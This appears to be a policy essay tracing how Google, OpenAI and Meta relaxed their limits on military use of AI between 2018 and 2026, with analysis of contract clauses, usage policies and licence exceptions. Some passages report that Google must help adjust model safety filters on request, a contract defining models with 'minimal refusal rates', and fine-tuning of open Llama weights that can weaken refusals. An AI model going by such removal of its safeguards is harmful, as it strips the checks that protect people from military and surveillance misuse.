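According to Alex Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), the list led Google to drop its bid for a $10 billion contract in 2018. Turner was a research scientist at Google DeepMind, the unit that builds Gemini, and quit over the 2026 agreement, so his essay is both an insider's account and a case against his former employer.

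In the three years after Maven, Google used machine learning to find corrosion on Navy ships, supported aircraft maintenance for the Air Force, supplied cloud security to a Pentagon technology office and won part of a large CIA cloud contract. None of this clearly conflicted with the list. Its work for Israel was more contentious. Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* describes Project Nimbus as a $1.2 billion contract supporting Israeli surveillance and military operations in Gaza and the West Bank. Google fired more than two dozen employees who protested against the contract in 2024.

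### The removal of the list

On 4 February 2025 Google deleted the whole section on applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, justified this in Google's *Responsible AI* by saying that billions of people now used AI, that bodies such as the G7 had published common standards, and that Google understood the risks better than in 2018. They also cited a global competition for leadership in AI, which they thought democracies should win, and wanted companies and governments with democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

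The new principles did not mention weapons, and the post did not say that the old list was gone. Google now promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether the benefits of each project "substantially outweigh potential risks". The old list had allowed this weighing of benefits against risks only for harmful technologies in general, but it now applied to weapons and surveillance too. The company would also consider whether a project needed custom research or used widely available technology.

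Hassabis later said in an interview that "nothing's changed about our principles". This is partly true, because Google had weighed benefits against risks since 2018, but it had ruled out weapons in advance instead of weighing them. Turner argues that a principle is a commitment people make beforehand so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and that a promise to weigh each case does not qualify.

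The published reasons only partly justify the change. A company that supplies a general-purpose technology to billions of people can hardly take responsibility for every use, but it can still promise not to design weapons. Competition is a more direct reason, though it was not new. In 2019 the investor Peter Thiel had argued that, in a choice between the United States and China, working with the US government was always the ethical decision. Google kept its list for more than five years after that. But The Decoder's report on the removal noted that by early 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic were all supplying the military or its contractors.

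### The Pentagon contract and the drone contest

On 14 July 2025 Google announced that it had won one of the Pentagon's four AI contracts. Documents obtained by The Intercept describe prototypes to "improve military advantage" and commit Google to briefing officials on adversaries' AI tactics, leading seminars on responsible AI and joining simulated exercises. The government had already authorised Google's "air-gapped" cloud, which runs cut off from outside networks, for secret and top-secret data, according to Google's announcement, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025).

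The Pentagon used Gemini for unclassified work first. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a portal that gave its staff access to the model. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the portal had 80,000 users at launch and 1.5 million daily users by June. In February 2026 Turner told colleagues of press reports that Google had removed some of the model's restrictions for unclassified work and had agreed to let the Pentagon use it there for "all lawful purposes". If the reports were right, Google had accepted the central term of the classified deal at least two months before signing it.

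That same month Google also turned down military work. Its proposal had been among the successful ones in a $100 million Pentagon contest to build technology that would let commanders direct swarms of autonomous drones by voice. Google withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to records described in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Later stages of the contest covered "target-related awareness and sharing" and "launch to termination". Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing", and its spokesperson did not answer questions about the review, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*.

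Google's withdrawal from the drone swarm contest is the best evidence that deleting the 2018 list did not remove every limit. Turner, who has no reason to flatter Google, infers from it that the company has a review that can sometimes stop a project. The withdrawal also fits the distinction between general-purpose and custom work, since a swarm controller would have been built for drones that might attack people. But Google did enter the contest, and a review under the 2018 list would probably have stopped it from applying.

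### The classified agreement

On Monday 27 April 2026, more than 600 employees sent Pichai a letter urging him to refuse all classified work, because Google could neither see nor stop harmful uses on classified networks. Google signed an amendment to its existing contract that same day. Many staff found out from news stories that colleagues shared in group chats. Turner says senior managers repeatedly assured him in March that Google would not accept such terms.

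The public knows the terms only through press reports. The Information broke the story, relying on one unnamed person, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon* (2026). A Pentagon official later confirmed the "lawful use" language to the Washington Examiner, for *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). As reported, the agreement has four important parts:

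- The Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful governmental purpose".
- Google gets no right "to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making".
- Google must help to adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks.
- Without "appropriate human oversight and control", the models "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons (including the choice of targets), and are not intended for either.

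Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, points out that "should not", unlike "shall not" or "will not", puts no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. To win a suit for breach of contract, a company has to show that the other side broke a promise, and the Pentagon made none here. Even if the wording were binding, it would forbid these uses only where human oversight was not "appropriate", a term that is central to Directive 3000.09 but undefined there. The military would decide what it meant.

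The part about filters weakens the restriction further. On Bullock's reading, if Gemini blocked a request to profile Americans from location data that the government had lawfully bought, Google would have to help change the settings responsible. The "should not" sentence would let Google complain but not keep the filter. Senator Warren (2026) noted in a July letter that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, and asked Hegseth for the full text of Google's contract and seven others.

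Bullock and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, consider Google's terms weaker than OpenAI's. Bullock cautions that OpenAI has published only a small portion of its contract, and that other parts may undermine its assurances.

### Google's defence

Google says that it is one of many companies supporting national security, with work on logistics, cybersecurity, translation, fleet maintenance and the defence of critical infrastructure. It says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Its spokesperson also told Bloomberg that giving the Pentagon access to commercial models, rather than building custom ones, was a responsible approach. On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, the company's president of global affairs, sent staff a note saying that Google strongly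 supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field" on lawful use. The note did not mention a deal.

The distinction between supplying a model and building a weapon is reasonable, since someone who sells spreadsheets to an army is less responsible for a bombing than someone who designs the bomb. But the distinction is weaker for a supplier that has agreed to adjust its product on request and has a contract to help the military apply it. Managers also reassured staff that the Pentagon would have only "API access", meaning that the Pentagon's software would send requests to the model through a standard interface. Turner guesses that the model runs on servers inside the military's isolated network, where Google cannot see the requests. This is plausible because Google already has authorisations for air-gapped systems.

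Google also says it reviews public-sector contracts against its principles, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Turner asks how Google can weigh benefits against risks when it cannot know how its technology will be used. Reviewers could refuse the drone contest because the announcement stated its purpose, but an agreement for any lawful purpose gives them no specific use to assess.

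### Why staff won in 2018 and lost in 2026

| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | About 4,000 | More than 600 at the signing, about 1,000 a week later |
| Resignations | Dozens in one month | At least four named people by October, and others without a public count |
| Internal channels | Many mailing lists and an internal social network | Google had closed the network and many of the lists |
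| Job security | Good, in a growing industry | Weaker, after layoffs and the 2024 firings |
| Rivals | Palantir took over after Google left | OpenAI and xAI had already signed, and the Pentagon had punished Anthropic for refusing |
| What staff opposed | A contract due for renewal | An amendment that managers negotiated in private |
| Outcome | No renewal, and a published list of limits | The agreement stands |

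The difference could be a case of Volokh's political-power slope, in which a first step changes who has a say over the next. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, said the company had learnt from that revolt to crack down on internal communication, and that organising was now harder. The journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) interviewed her for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, along with a DeepMind researcher who thought that automation and shrinking headcounts had also left staff with less power.

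Google's closure of the channels only partly matches the mechanism Volokh describes, in which a loosening weakens the people who oppose it. Google closed the channels after it had refused military work, so it was reacting to a tightening. Project Nimbus is a closer match. Google took a contract, employees protested, and the company fired protesters, which gave the remaining staff a reason to keep quiet when the next contract came. By 2026, a group inside Google also had a stake in military sales. Several employees who had worked on the drone bid were disappointed when the company withdrew.

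No known document connects the 2024 firings with the 2026 decision, and two dozen departures cannot explain why thousands fewer people signed. Some employees may have changed their minds about military work, and the DeepMind researcher said that many others had never heard of the deal or the letter. Staff also had less time. In 2018 they opposed a contract that everyone knew about and won in about two months. In 2026 the main letter reached Pichai on the day Google signed the deal.

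Employees still had some influence. About 250 had petitioned Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, to oppose a deal, and in March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The *New York Times* reported that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Maven, and that the brief added to their concerns. Turner believes Dean could have stopped the agreement by threatening to leave. This can't be tested, though xAI and OpenAI had already given the Pentagon alternatives.

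Protest has continued without any known change to the terms. In May DeepMind's British staff voted to unionise, Beatrice Nolan (2026) reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*. René Mayrhofer, a director of Android security, resigned over the deal, writing that management had "lost its moral compass". Dean left by August, though he has not publicly linked his departure to the Pentagon. The researchers Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori resigned in October. Liguori had been on leave since the signing. Biddle (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that she objected to current military contracts rather than speculative dangers from AI. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that the Pentagon added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok to GenAI.mil on 31 August,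 which has probably reduced Google's bargaining power.

### The five questions

Google tightened its restrictions in 2018. Then, in under fifteen months from February 2025, it deleted the list, took the Pentagon contract, reportedly accepted any lawful use for unclassified work, and accepted it for classified work. During the same period, it also took a step in the other direction by withdrawing from the drone contest.

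The best-documented mechanism is that earlier steps made later ones easier. Google made the classified agreement by amending the July 2025 contract, and had already built a secure cloud that could run Gemini. Google also treated general-purpose tools differently from custom work in 2018, wrote the distinction into its 2025 test and used it to defend the 2026 agreement. The distinction may be a principle that the company has applied consistently, or an excuse that has covered more each time, as the experiments on gradual cheating would lead one to expect.

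Competition with rivals that already had defence customers may have led Google to delete its list in 2025. Hegseth's demand for any lawful use cannot have caused the deletion, because he issued it eleven months later, in 2026. The demand does explain most of the timing of the classified agreement, and its central clause. By 1 May eight companies with different histories had agreements for classified networks, and xAI, OpenAI and Google had all signed within about nine weeks.

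If the list had still been in place that April, Google would probably have signed anyway. It could have deleted the list then, or argued that a general-purpose model is not a weapon, which the 2018 wording more or less allowed. The removal more likely affected the contract's terms and how much criticism Google faced for signing. Signing with the list in place would have invited accusations of breaking a published promise, and managers could have used that promise to ask for binding language. OpenAI had publicly committed to limits on surveillance and weapons, and seems to have obtained firmer wording than Google did. But Google was negotiating after the Pentagon had punished Anthropic, which could account for the difference by itself. The July 2025 contract did not clearly depend on the removal either, because Anthropic signed a similar one while keeping its own prohibitions.

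The 2018 list was a good stopping point in most respects. It was public and had a reason behind it, and Google gave up a large contract to keep it. But Google could delete the list without anyone else's agreement, and did so after more than six years. Its present limit seems to be that it will supply general models but will not build weapons. Google kept to that limit in February 2026 by withdrawing from a $100 million contest. However, it has not published the limit and gave the Pentagon a different reason for withdrawing, so it could abandon the limit without anyone outside noticing.

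The 2025 removal looks like a revision that Google only partly justified. Its reasons did not rely on earlier exceptions, and some of them might have persuaded the people who wrote the list, but none explained why a ban on designing weapons had to go. The 2026 agreement is explained more by the common cause, with some erosion. Google defends it by citing "industry-standard practices and terms" and a consensus in the field. Without the references to what other companies had accepted, the defence still supports working with the military but gives no reason for giving up the veto.

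## OpenAI, 2023–2026

OpenAI dropped its ban on military work a year before Google did. It has published several clauses of its Pentagon agreement, while Google has published none of its own, so outsiders can compare some of what OpenAI announced with what it signed.

### Three versions of the usage policy

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". It is unclear whether OpenAI applied the military ban. When The Intercept (2023) asked if the company would enforce it, OpenAI would not discuss the question.

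In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its ban on military and warfare uses with a general rule against harm and did not announce the change. Within days, The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* reported it and compared the two texts. OpenAI changed the wording again in its *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October 2025.

| | Until 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 | From 29 October 2025 |
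|---|---|---|---|
| Harm in general | No activity with a high risk of physical harm | No harming yourself or others | No terrorism or violence |
| Weapons | No "weapons development" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included |
| Military work | No "military and warfare" | Not mentioned | No national security or intelligence work without OpenAI's "review and approval" |

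The 2025 version also forbids customers to automate high-stakes decisions in national security without human review.

OpenAI first said it made the 2024 change because it wanted a clearer and more readable policy. Its spokesperson, Niko Felix, told The Intercept that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp, and declined to say whether it covered all military use. In a later email he added a second reason, that some national security work fitted OpenAI's mission, such as the cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, made a similar point at the World Economic Forum, saying that many people had thought the old "blanket prohibition" ruled out work they considered worthwhile, according to NBC San Diego.

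OpenAI's wish to do cybersecurity work was a good reason to allow that work, but it does not explain why the company removed the word "warfare." OpenAI could have kept the ban and listed exceptions, much as Google in 2018 named the military work it would still do. Lucy Suchman, a scholar of artificial intelligence, told The Intercept that changing "military and warfare" to "weapons" left OpenAI room to support military operations as long as it did not develop weapons in a narrow sense.

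The October 2025 version is stricter in one respect, because it covers buying weapons as well as developing and using them. National security work returned to the list of restricted uses, but OpenAI can approve it, and the policy gives no criteria for approval. Outsiders can see that OpenAI may grant exceptions but not which ones it has granted. The weapons rule has no provision for approval.

### From cybersecurity to a Pentagon contract

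In December 2024 OpenAI agreed to work with Anduril, a defence company, on systems to counter drones. According to Quartz's *OpenAI just got a $200 million U.S. defense contract*, OpenAI had also hired a former Pentagon official to lead its national security policy team and brought in a former head of the US National Security Agency. In January 2024 an OpenAI spokesperson had said that customers could not use its tools to destroy property. Bringing down a drone does that, although few people would object to soldiers defending themselves this way.

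OpenAI's first direct contract with the Pentagon followed in June 2025. It covered military healthcare, data analysis and cyber defence, and every use had to comply with OpenAI's usage policies, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s Defense Department deal targets healthcare data analysis and cyber defense*. Contract papers obtained by The Intercept describe wider aims, including refining models for "intelligence analysis, cybersecurity, and autonomous systems", language that also appears in the contracts of Google, Anthropic and xAI. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, thinks this casts doubt on the red lines that companies later announced. The phrase "autonomous systems" alone does not prove a breach, because it can refer to unarmed vehicles.

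### The drone-swarm trial

Two days after Google withdrew from the Pentagon's drone-swarm contest, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI was working with two of the companies chosen to compete. People familiar with the matter said its technology would only turn commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions for the drones, and would not operate the swarm, integrate weapons or have authority over targets. The Decoder noted that xAI, by contrast, was working on the whole project.

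An OpenAI spokesperson said that the use of its open models in the trial would have to comply with its usage policy. Whether it could comply is disputed. Sarah Shoker, who led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on its military policies before leaving in June 2025, sets out two readings in *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*. On the first, a voice tool in a "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, helps to build a weapon, so the policy forbids it. On the second, the model is only a translator, because it can be judged separately from the weapon system around it.

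Suppose a commander tells a drone swarm to search a valley and attack the trucks there. The model converts the sentence into a location and a command, and other software flies the drones and finds the trucks. Few people would call the maker of a radio that carries such orders a weapons developer, but the model also interprets the order, and a mistake could send the drones to the wrong valley.

The October 2025 wording supports the first reading, since it bans the "use" of weapons, and giving orders to armed drones is part of using them. The second reading is easier to defend if the drones in the trial were unarmed, but it is unclear whether they were. Shoker is sceptical of companies that call their work "non-offensive", as Google did over Project Maven. She thinks the label either dampens criticism or reflects a misunderstanding of how people and machines share authority in war.

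OpenAI could do little to enforce either reading. Anyone can download an open model and run it on their own computers, so the company can't check logs or use a classifier to block requests. Its assurance about the trial therefore depended on its partners' compliance.

### The classified agreement, clause by clause

On 27 February 2026 OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The two sides had begun negotiating only two days earlier, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *A Tale of Three Contracts* (2026). Sam Altman later admitted that the deal was rushed. On 28 February the company announced three red lines and published some of the contract's wording in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026).

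| Red line as announced | Limit in the first published clauses | What the clause leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing autonomous weapons | No independently directing them "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" | Weapons for which no rule requires human control |
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with" existing authorities | Large-scale analysis that those authorities allow |
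| No high-stakes automated decisions | None that "require approval by a human decisionmaker" under the same authorities | Decisions for which no rule requires approval |

The contract first lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with applicable law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues that these qualifications add almost nothing, because "applicable law" repeats "lawful", the Pentagon sets its own operational requirements, and it could probably set the safety protocols too.

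The contract's limit on autonomous weapons applies only where another rule requires human control. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", a looser standard than control, and no US statute bans lethal autonomous weapons. The clause may therefore prohibit very little at present. The next sentence of the contract requires testing before AI is used in autonomous weapons, which suggests the parties expected that such use might occur.

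The surveillance clause has a similar weakness. The digital rights group EFF asked what "unconstrained" means and who decides. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told Fortune that using AI to analyse enough of the data the government lawfully buys from brokers may in effect be mass surveillance of Americans (*OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, 2026).

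OpenAI also says its contract fixes the rules on surveillance and weapons as they stood at signing. Katrina Mulligan, who runs OpenAI's national security partnerships, wrote that the company intended "applicable law" to mean the law when the parties signed. Howard and Versweyveld argue that the published wording does not achieve this. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court interpreted a similar phrase as requiring savings banks to obey new laws as they came into force. Parties who want to exclude later changes in the law usually write a special clause, and the published text has none. The contract gives the date of Directive 3000.09, but Howard and Versweyveld think the sentence containing it only describes the directive and does not bind the Pentagon to that version.

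Some of their other cases are less relevant. In *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v. Mottley* (1911), a couple lost lifetime rail passes because Congress had since banned free travel, which shows that a contract cannot permit what a later law forbids. Here, people worry instead that the Pentagon will loosen a rule, and a contract can be stricter than the law. Procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman therefore thinks a freeze could work if the full contract supports it. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026), she finds limited support for one in the published excerpt.

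Tillipman also explains that repeating the law in a contract can have some value, because OpenAI could not sue over other people's Fourth Amendment rights but could claim that the Pentagon had broken its agreement. OpenAI says it could end the contract in that case, but its right to do so depends on terms it has not published.

### Cloud, software and staff

OpenAI relies less on these clauses than on how it supplies the model. It runs the model only in the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the weapon itself. *All Lawful Use*, an anonymous guest post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that a model in the cloud could steer a drone over a remote link, as human pilots do. The cloud limit does make it harder to use the model in weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams the link. It does not cover OpenAI's open models, which a contractor can install on any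 suitable hardware.

OpenAI also says it has "full discretion" over its safety software and will not supply models without safeguards. According to Astral Codex Ten, nothing else OpenAI cites would enforce its red lines. OpenAI has not published the clause that gives it this discretion. OpenAI said that other developers, by contrast, relied mainly on usage policies. But Mowshowitz says Anthropic's model for classified networks already had trained refusals, classifiers and engineers on site.

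OpenAI's third safeguard is its own staff with security clearances. The amended contract that The Intercept obtained provides for company engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers may also watch for misuse, but the government blacked out the section on oversight. Altman told employees at an all-hands meeting in early March, "You do not get to make operational decisions." He added that Hegseth would have the final say on how the Pentagon used the contract, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026).

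### The amendments of 2 March

The first version of the deal drew strong opposition. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped make Claude the top app in Apple's App Store. Altman then approached Emil Michael at the Pentagon, and within days the two sides agreed on stricter wording, although they had not formally signed it when Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the change.

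The new wording bars the Pentagon from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, and OpenAI says the ban covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from brokers. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the service without a new agreement.

This did tighten the restrictions. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, thought the restriction on bought data went beyond current law, if the Pentagon applied it in good faith. The lawyer Charlie Bullock called the change a significant improvement on the issue of surveillance, but pointed out that it did nothing about autonomous weapons. Carson is not neutral, because he co-founded a political group partly funded by Anthropic, but his praise carries more weight because Anthropic is OpenAI's competitor.

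Carson then described how a hostile government lawyer might get around the new terms. Surveillance law defines "surveillance" as intercepting communications, so the lawyer could argue that analysing bought location data does not count. "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest persistence, so a single query for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York might not count as either. Tillipman worries about the word "intentionally", because the Pentagon could describe information on Americans as a by-product of another task.

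Carson also doubted that the contract contained the NSA exclusion. OpenAI has published the surveillance wording but no clause about the intelligence agencies. Mulligan further weakened confidence by writing that the Pentagon had no legal authority to collect or analyse commercial data at scale. A declassified 2022 intelligence report had described the Pentagon doing this.

### The "minimal refusal rates" document

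In September 2026 Biddle reported that the Pentagon had released a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, under which the company would refine "OpenAI Mission Models". The document defined these as models designed for national security with "minimal refusal rates". A separate paper showed that OpenAI and the government had agreed to the contents of P00003 on 6 February, three weeks before the classified deal.

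OpenAI says that the Pentagon proposed the phrase in an earlier draft, that OpenAI rejected it, and that the signed agreement does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase is in none of its active contracts with the company. But The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received were labeled as drafts. A Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the released version was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the released version was not final and promised the correct one, but gave no date.

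The 6 February signature does not contradict OpenAI's denial, because the two sides may have signed a P00003 that no longer had the phrase. But a story that changed after a call to the company is weak evidence for the denial, and only the signed text would settle the matter. The 27 February version has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out the section's entire text.

The phrase might also mean less than it seems to. Consumer ChatGPT refuses to help prioritise targets for airstrikes, and any model used for military intelligence work would have to refuse less often. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, thinks the phrase probably refers to a model with few or no safeguards. OpenAI said in February that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. If it had accepted the phrase, it would have had to explain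 which refusals it considered key.

### Developments since March

In a letter to Amnesty International on 12 May, OpenAI (2026) repeated its three red lines and said that its agreement with the Pentagon contained them. The letter differs from OpenAI's earlier statements in two small ways. The October policy requires "human review" of high-stakes decisions, but the letter refers to "appropriate human review", adding the flexible word used in Directive 3000.09. In February OpenAI had said it could end the contract over a breach, but in the letter it said it would work with the Pentagon to remedy any use that did not comply.

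The Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies on 1 May. In July, Warren asked Hegseth whether OpenAI's terms of that date were the same as those of 28 February. No answer seems to be public.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced an agreement with the NSA. Mulligan said in March that she would want to work with the agency under the right safeguards. In August a senior NSA official said the agency wanted access to all AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The NSA has a key role in a new voluntary programme for testing models, but the official did not name the companies taking part. A company could let the NSA test a model without letting it use the model for intelligence work.

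OpenAI's military work has also spread beyond the United States. In November it gave NATO access to its most advanced cybersecurity AI and helped the alliance's staff build and deploy AI agents in an exercise, according to *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026). This work is similar to what OpenAI cited to justify the 2024 change.

### The five questions

OpenAI loosened its restrictions on military use in four main steps. It deleted the military ban in January 2024 and accepted a Pentagon contract subject to its usage policies in June 2025. In February 2026 its technology became part of the drone trial, and the company accepted all lawful purposes as the baseline for classified work. The wider weapons wording of October 2025 and the March amendments tightened the restrictions.

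Two mechanisms have some support. The 2025 contract made the next step easier because the Pentagon could amend its existing agreement with OpenAI, which helps explain how the two sides could finish in three days. By then OpenAI also had a national security team whose work depended on government customers, as in Volokh's political-power slope, although no known document shows that the team changed the decision. The 2024 deletion resembles his small-change tolerance because OpenAI made it as part of a general rewrite for clarity, but reporters noticed it at once.

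Hegseth's demand for any lawful use explains much of the 2026 agreement. xAI had accepted classified terms a few days earlier, and Google followed two months later. The demand cannot explain why OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in 2024, two years earlier, when the Pentagon was still only exploring language models. If OpenAI had kept the ban until 2026, it would have had no contract to amend and could hardly have replaced Anthropic within a day, though it might still have signed later. The early steps probably affected how fast OpenAI reached an agreement more than whether it reached one.

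The rule against weapons was the most durable stopping point on paper, since all three versions of the usage policy include some form of it. It is much less secure in practice, because the published clauses of the classified agreement do not mention the policy and allow autonomous weapons wherever no rule requires human control. The exclusion of the intelligence agencies is easier to recognise, because an agency either has access or does not. It appears to have held so far, but OpenAI won it only after a public protest, and one new agreement could end it.

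The 2024 change was partly a revision. OpenAI wanted to build cybersecurity tools, a reason that did not depend on any earlier exception and might have persuaded the people who wrote the ban to narrow it, but that did not justify deleting it. OpenAI defended the 2026 agreement by saying that the military needed strong models and that the company wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and AI companies. These reasons do not depend on earlier steps either, but they support working with the Pentagon, not replacing the company's own limits with the government's interpretation of the law. Outside pressure explains that concession better.

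Shoker instead attributes companies' vague military policies to their leaders' wish to preserve "optionality", the freedom to change course. OpenAI's refusal to say whether it would enforce the 2023 ban, or whether the 2024 rule covered all military use, supports this, as does the lack of published criteria for the approval process. She acknowledges that she relies only on public reporting. Some of the vagueness also has a more innocent explanation, since a policy for millions of customers has to be general. But people disagreed about whether even the fairly specific October 2025 weapons rule allowed the drone trial.

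If Shoker is right, a company with a vague policy can take on more dangerous work without visibly changing the policy, so counting changes to its text will miss much of the loosening. OpenAI moved from working on cybersecurity tools to working on voice control for drone swarms while the wording of its weapons rule became stricter.

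## Meta's Llama licence, 2023–2025

Meta loosened its restriction on military use without rewriting it. It released its language model Llama 2 in July 2023 with a usage policy that prohibited military use. In November 2024 Meta exempted US national-security agencies and their contractors, and it later exempted several more governments. The ban stayed in Llama's usage policies, so comparing only those texts would not reveal the change.

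Under Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy*, users agree not to use the model, or let others use it, to plan or develop activities that "present a risk of death or bodily harm". The policy's examples begin with "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage", and include weapon development and anything subject to US arms export rules. Meta seems to have read this as covering more than military uses that might hurt someone, because it presented even work on aircraft maintenance documents as part of its exception to the policy. The wording also allows a narrower reading, under which an army could use the model to summarise its supply records.

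### Restrictions on a model that anyone can download

Meta publishes Llama's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its answers. Anyone who has the weights can copy the model or fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data. Meta confirms in its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* that it cannot see what people type into a downloaded model or what the model produces. It also cannot cut off access, and fine-tuning can weaken any refusals it has trained into the model. Meta must therefore rely on the licence, which it can enforce only against someone it can identify and take to court.

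Llama 2's training may have done little to support the military clause from the start. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), Meta trained Llama 2 to reduce risks such as criminal activity, hateful or harmful content, and unqualified advice. Meta's examples did not include military work.

On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, had built on Llama. Six researchers from three institutions, two of them part of the army's main research body, had described their work in a paper that June. Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) recounts that they fine-tuned a version of Llama 2 on 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for gathering intelligence and answering questions for commanders. Separately, two researchers at a Chinese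 state aircraft maker described using Llama 2 to train strategies for electronic jamming.

Nobody outside China seems to know how good ChatBIT was or whether the army used it. The researchers wrote that it beat some models that were about 90% as capable as ChatGPT-4, but did not say how they measured this. Joelle Pineau, a Meta vice president, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens, or fragments of text, used to train most models. The small number of records matters less than her comparison suggests, because the researchers started from a model that Meta had already trained on a vast amount of text.

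Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorised", but it could not undo the download. It also argued that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in AI. Analysts at RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, noted that Llama 3's policy prohibited military applications but was difficult to enforce. In practice the ban mostly restrained organisations that worry about breaching a licence, and US defence contractors are much more likely to worry than Chinese military laboratories. OpenAI had the same difficulty when contractors used its open models in the Pentagon's drone trial.

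### The exceptions

Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception for the United States on 4 November 2024. *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) named fourteen partner companies, including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. Some of their projects were clerical, such as Lockheed Martin's use of Llama in a tool that processes large quantities of data on its own premises (Lockheed Martin, 2024). Scale AI went further and fine-tuned Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which helps to plan military operations and analyse an adversary's vulnerabilities, according to *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts*. The researchers behind ChatBIT also fine-tuned Llama, but without Meta's permission.

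Close allies gained access at almost the same time. NDTV's *Meta Opens Its AI Models To US Defence Agencies And Contractors* (2024) reported that by 5 November a Meta spokesperson had confirmed that agencies and contractors in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand could use Llama too. The extension covered all of the United States' partners in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing group, but not Israel.

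Meta would have no say in how US agencies or their partners used Llama. The spokesperson said that countries were responsible for using AI ethically and in line with international law. Meta had thus in effect accepted an any-lawful-use clause fourteen months before Hegseth demanded one. It published no list of uses that remained prohibited, such as weapons that choose their own targets, so the later exceptions could allow new customers but hardly any new uses.

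In September 2025, Meta added France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, NATO and the institutions of the European Union to the allies given access to Llama (Kaplan 2025, *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies*). Joel Kaplan, Clegg's successor, called this a "step-by-step approach" and said that Meta would consider further countries in consultation with the US government. Days earlier, Meta had announced that Llama would be accessible to all US government agencies, according to MediaPost's *Meta Makes Its AI Models Available To US Military, Government Allies*.

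Kaplan also described Meta's work with Anduril on wearable devices for US soldiers, which he called the largest effort of its kind to improve their perception and decision-making. Equipment that helps soldiers make decisions in combat is closer to the use of force than software that summarises maintenance manuals. The Llama clause would not have prevented Meta's work on these devices, because it restricts only licensees' use of the model.

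### Meta's reasons

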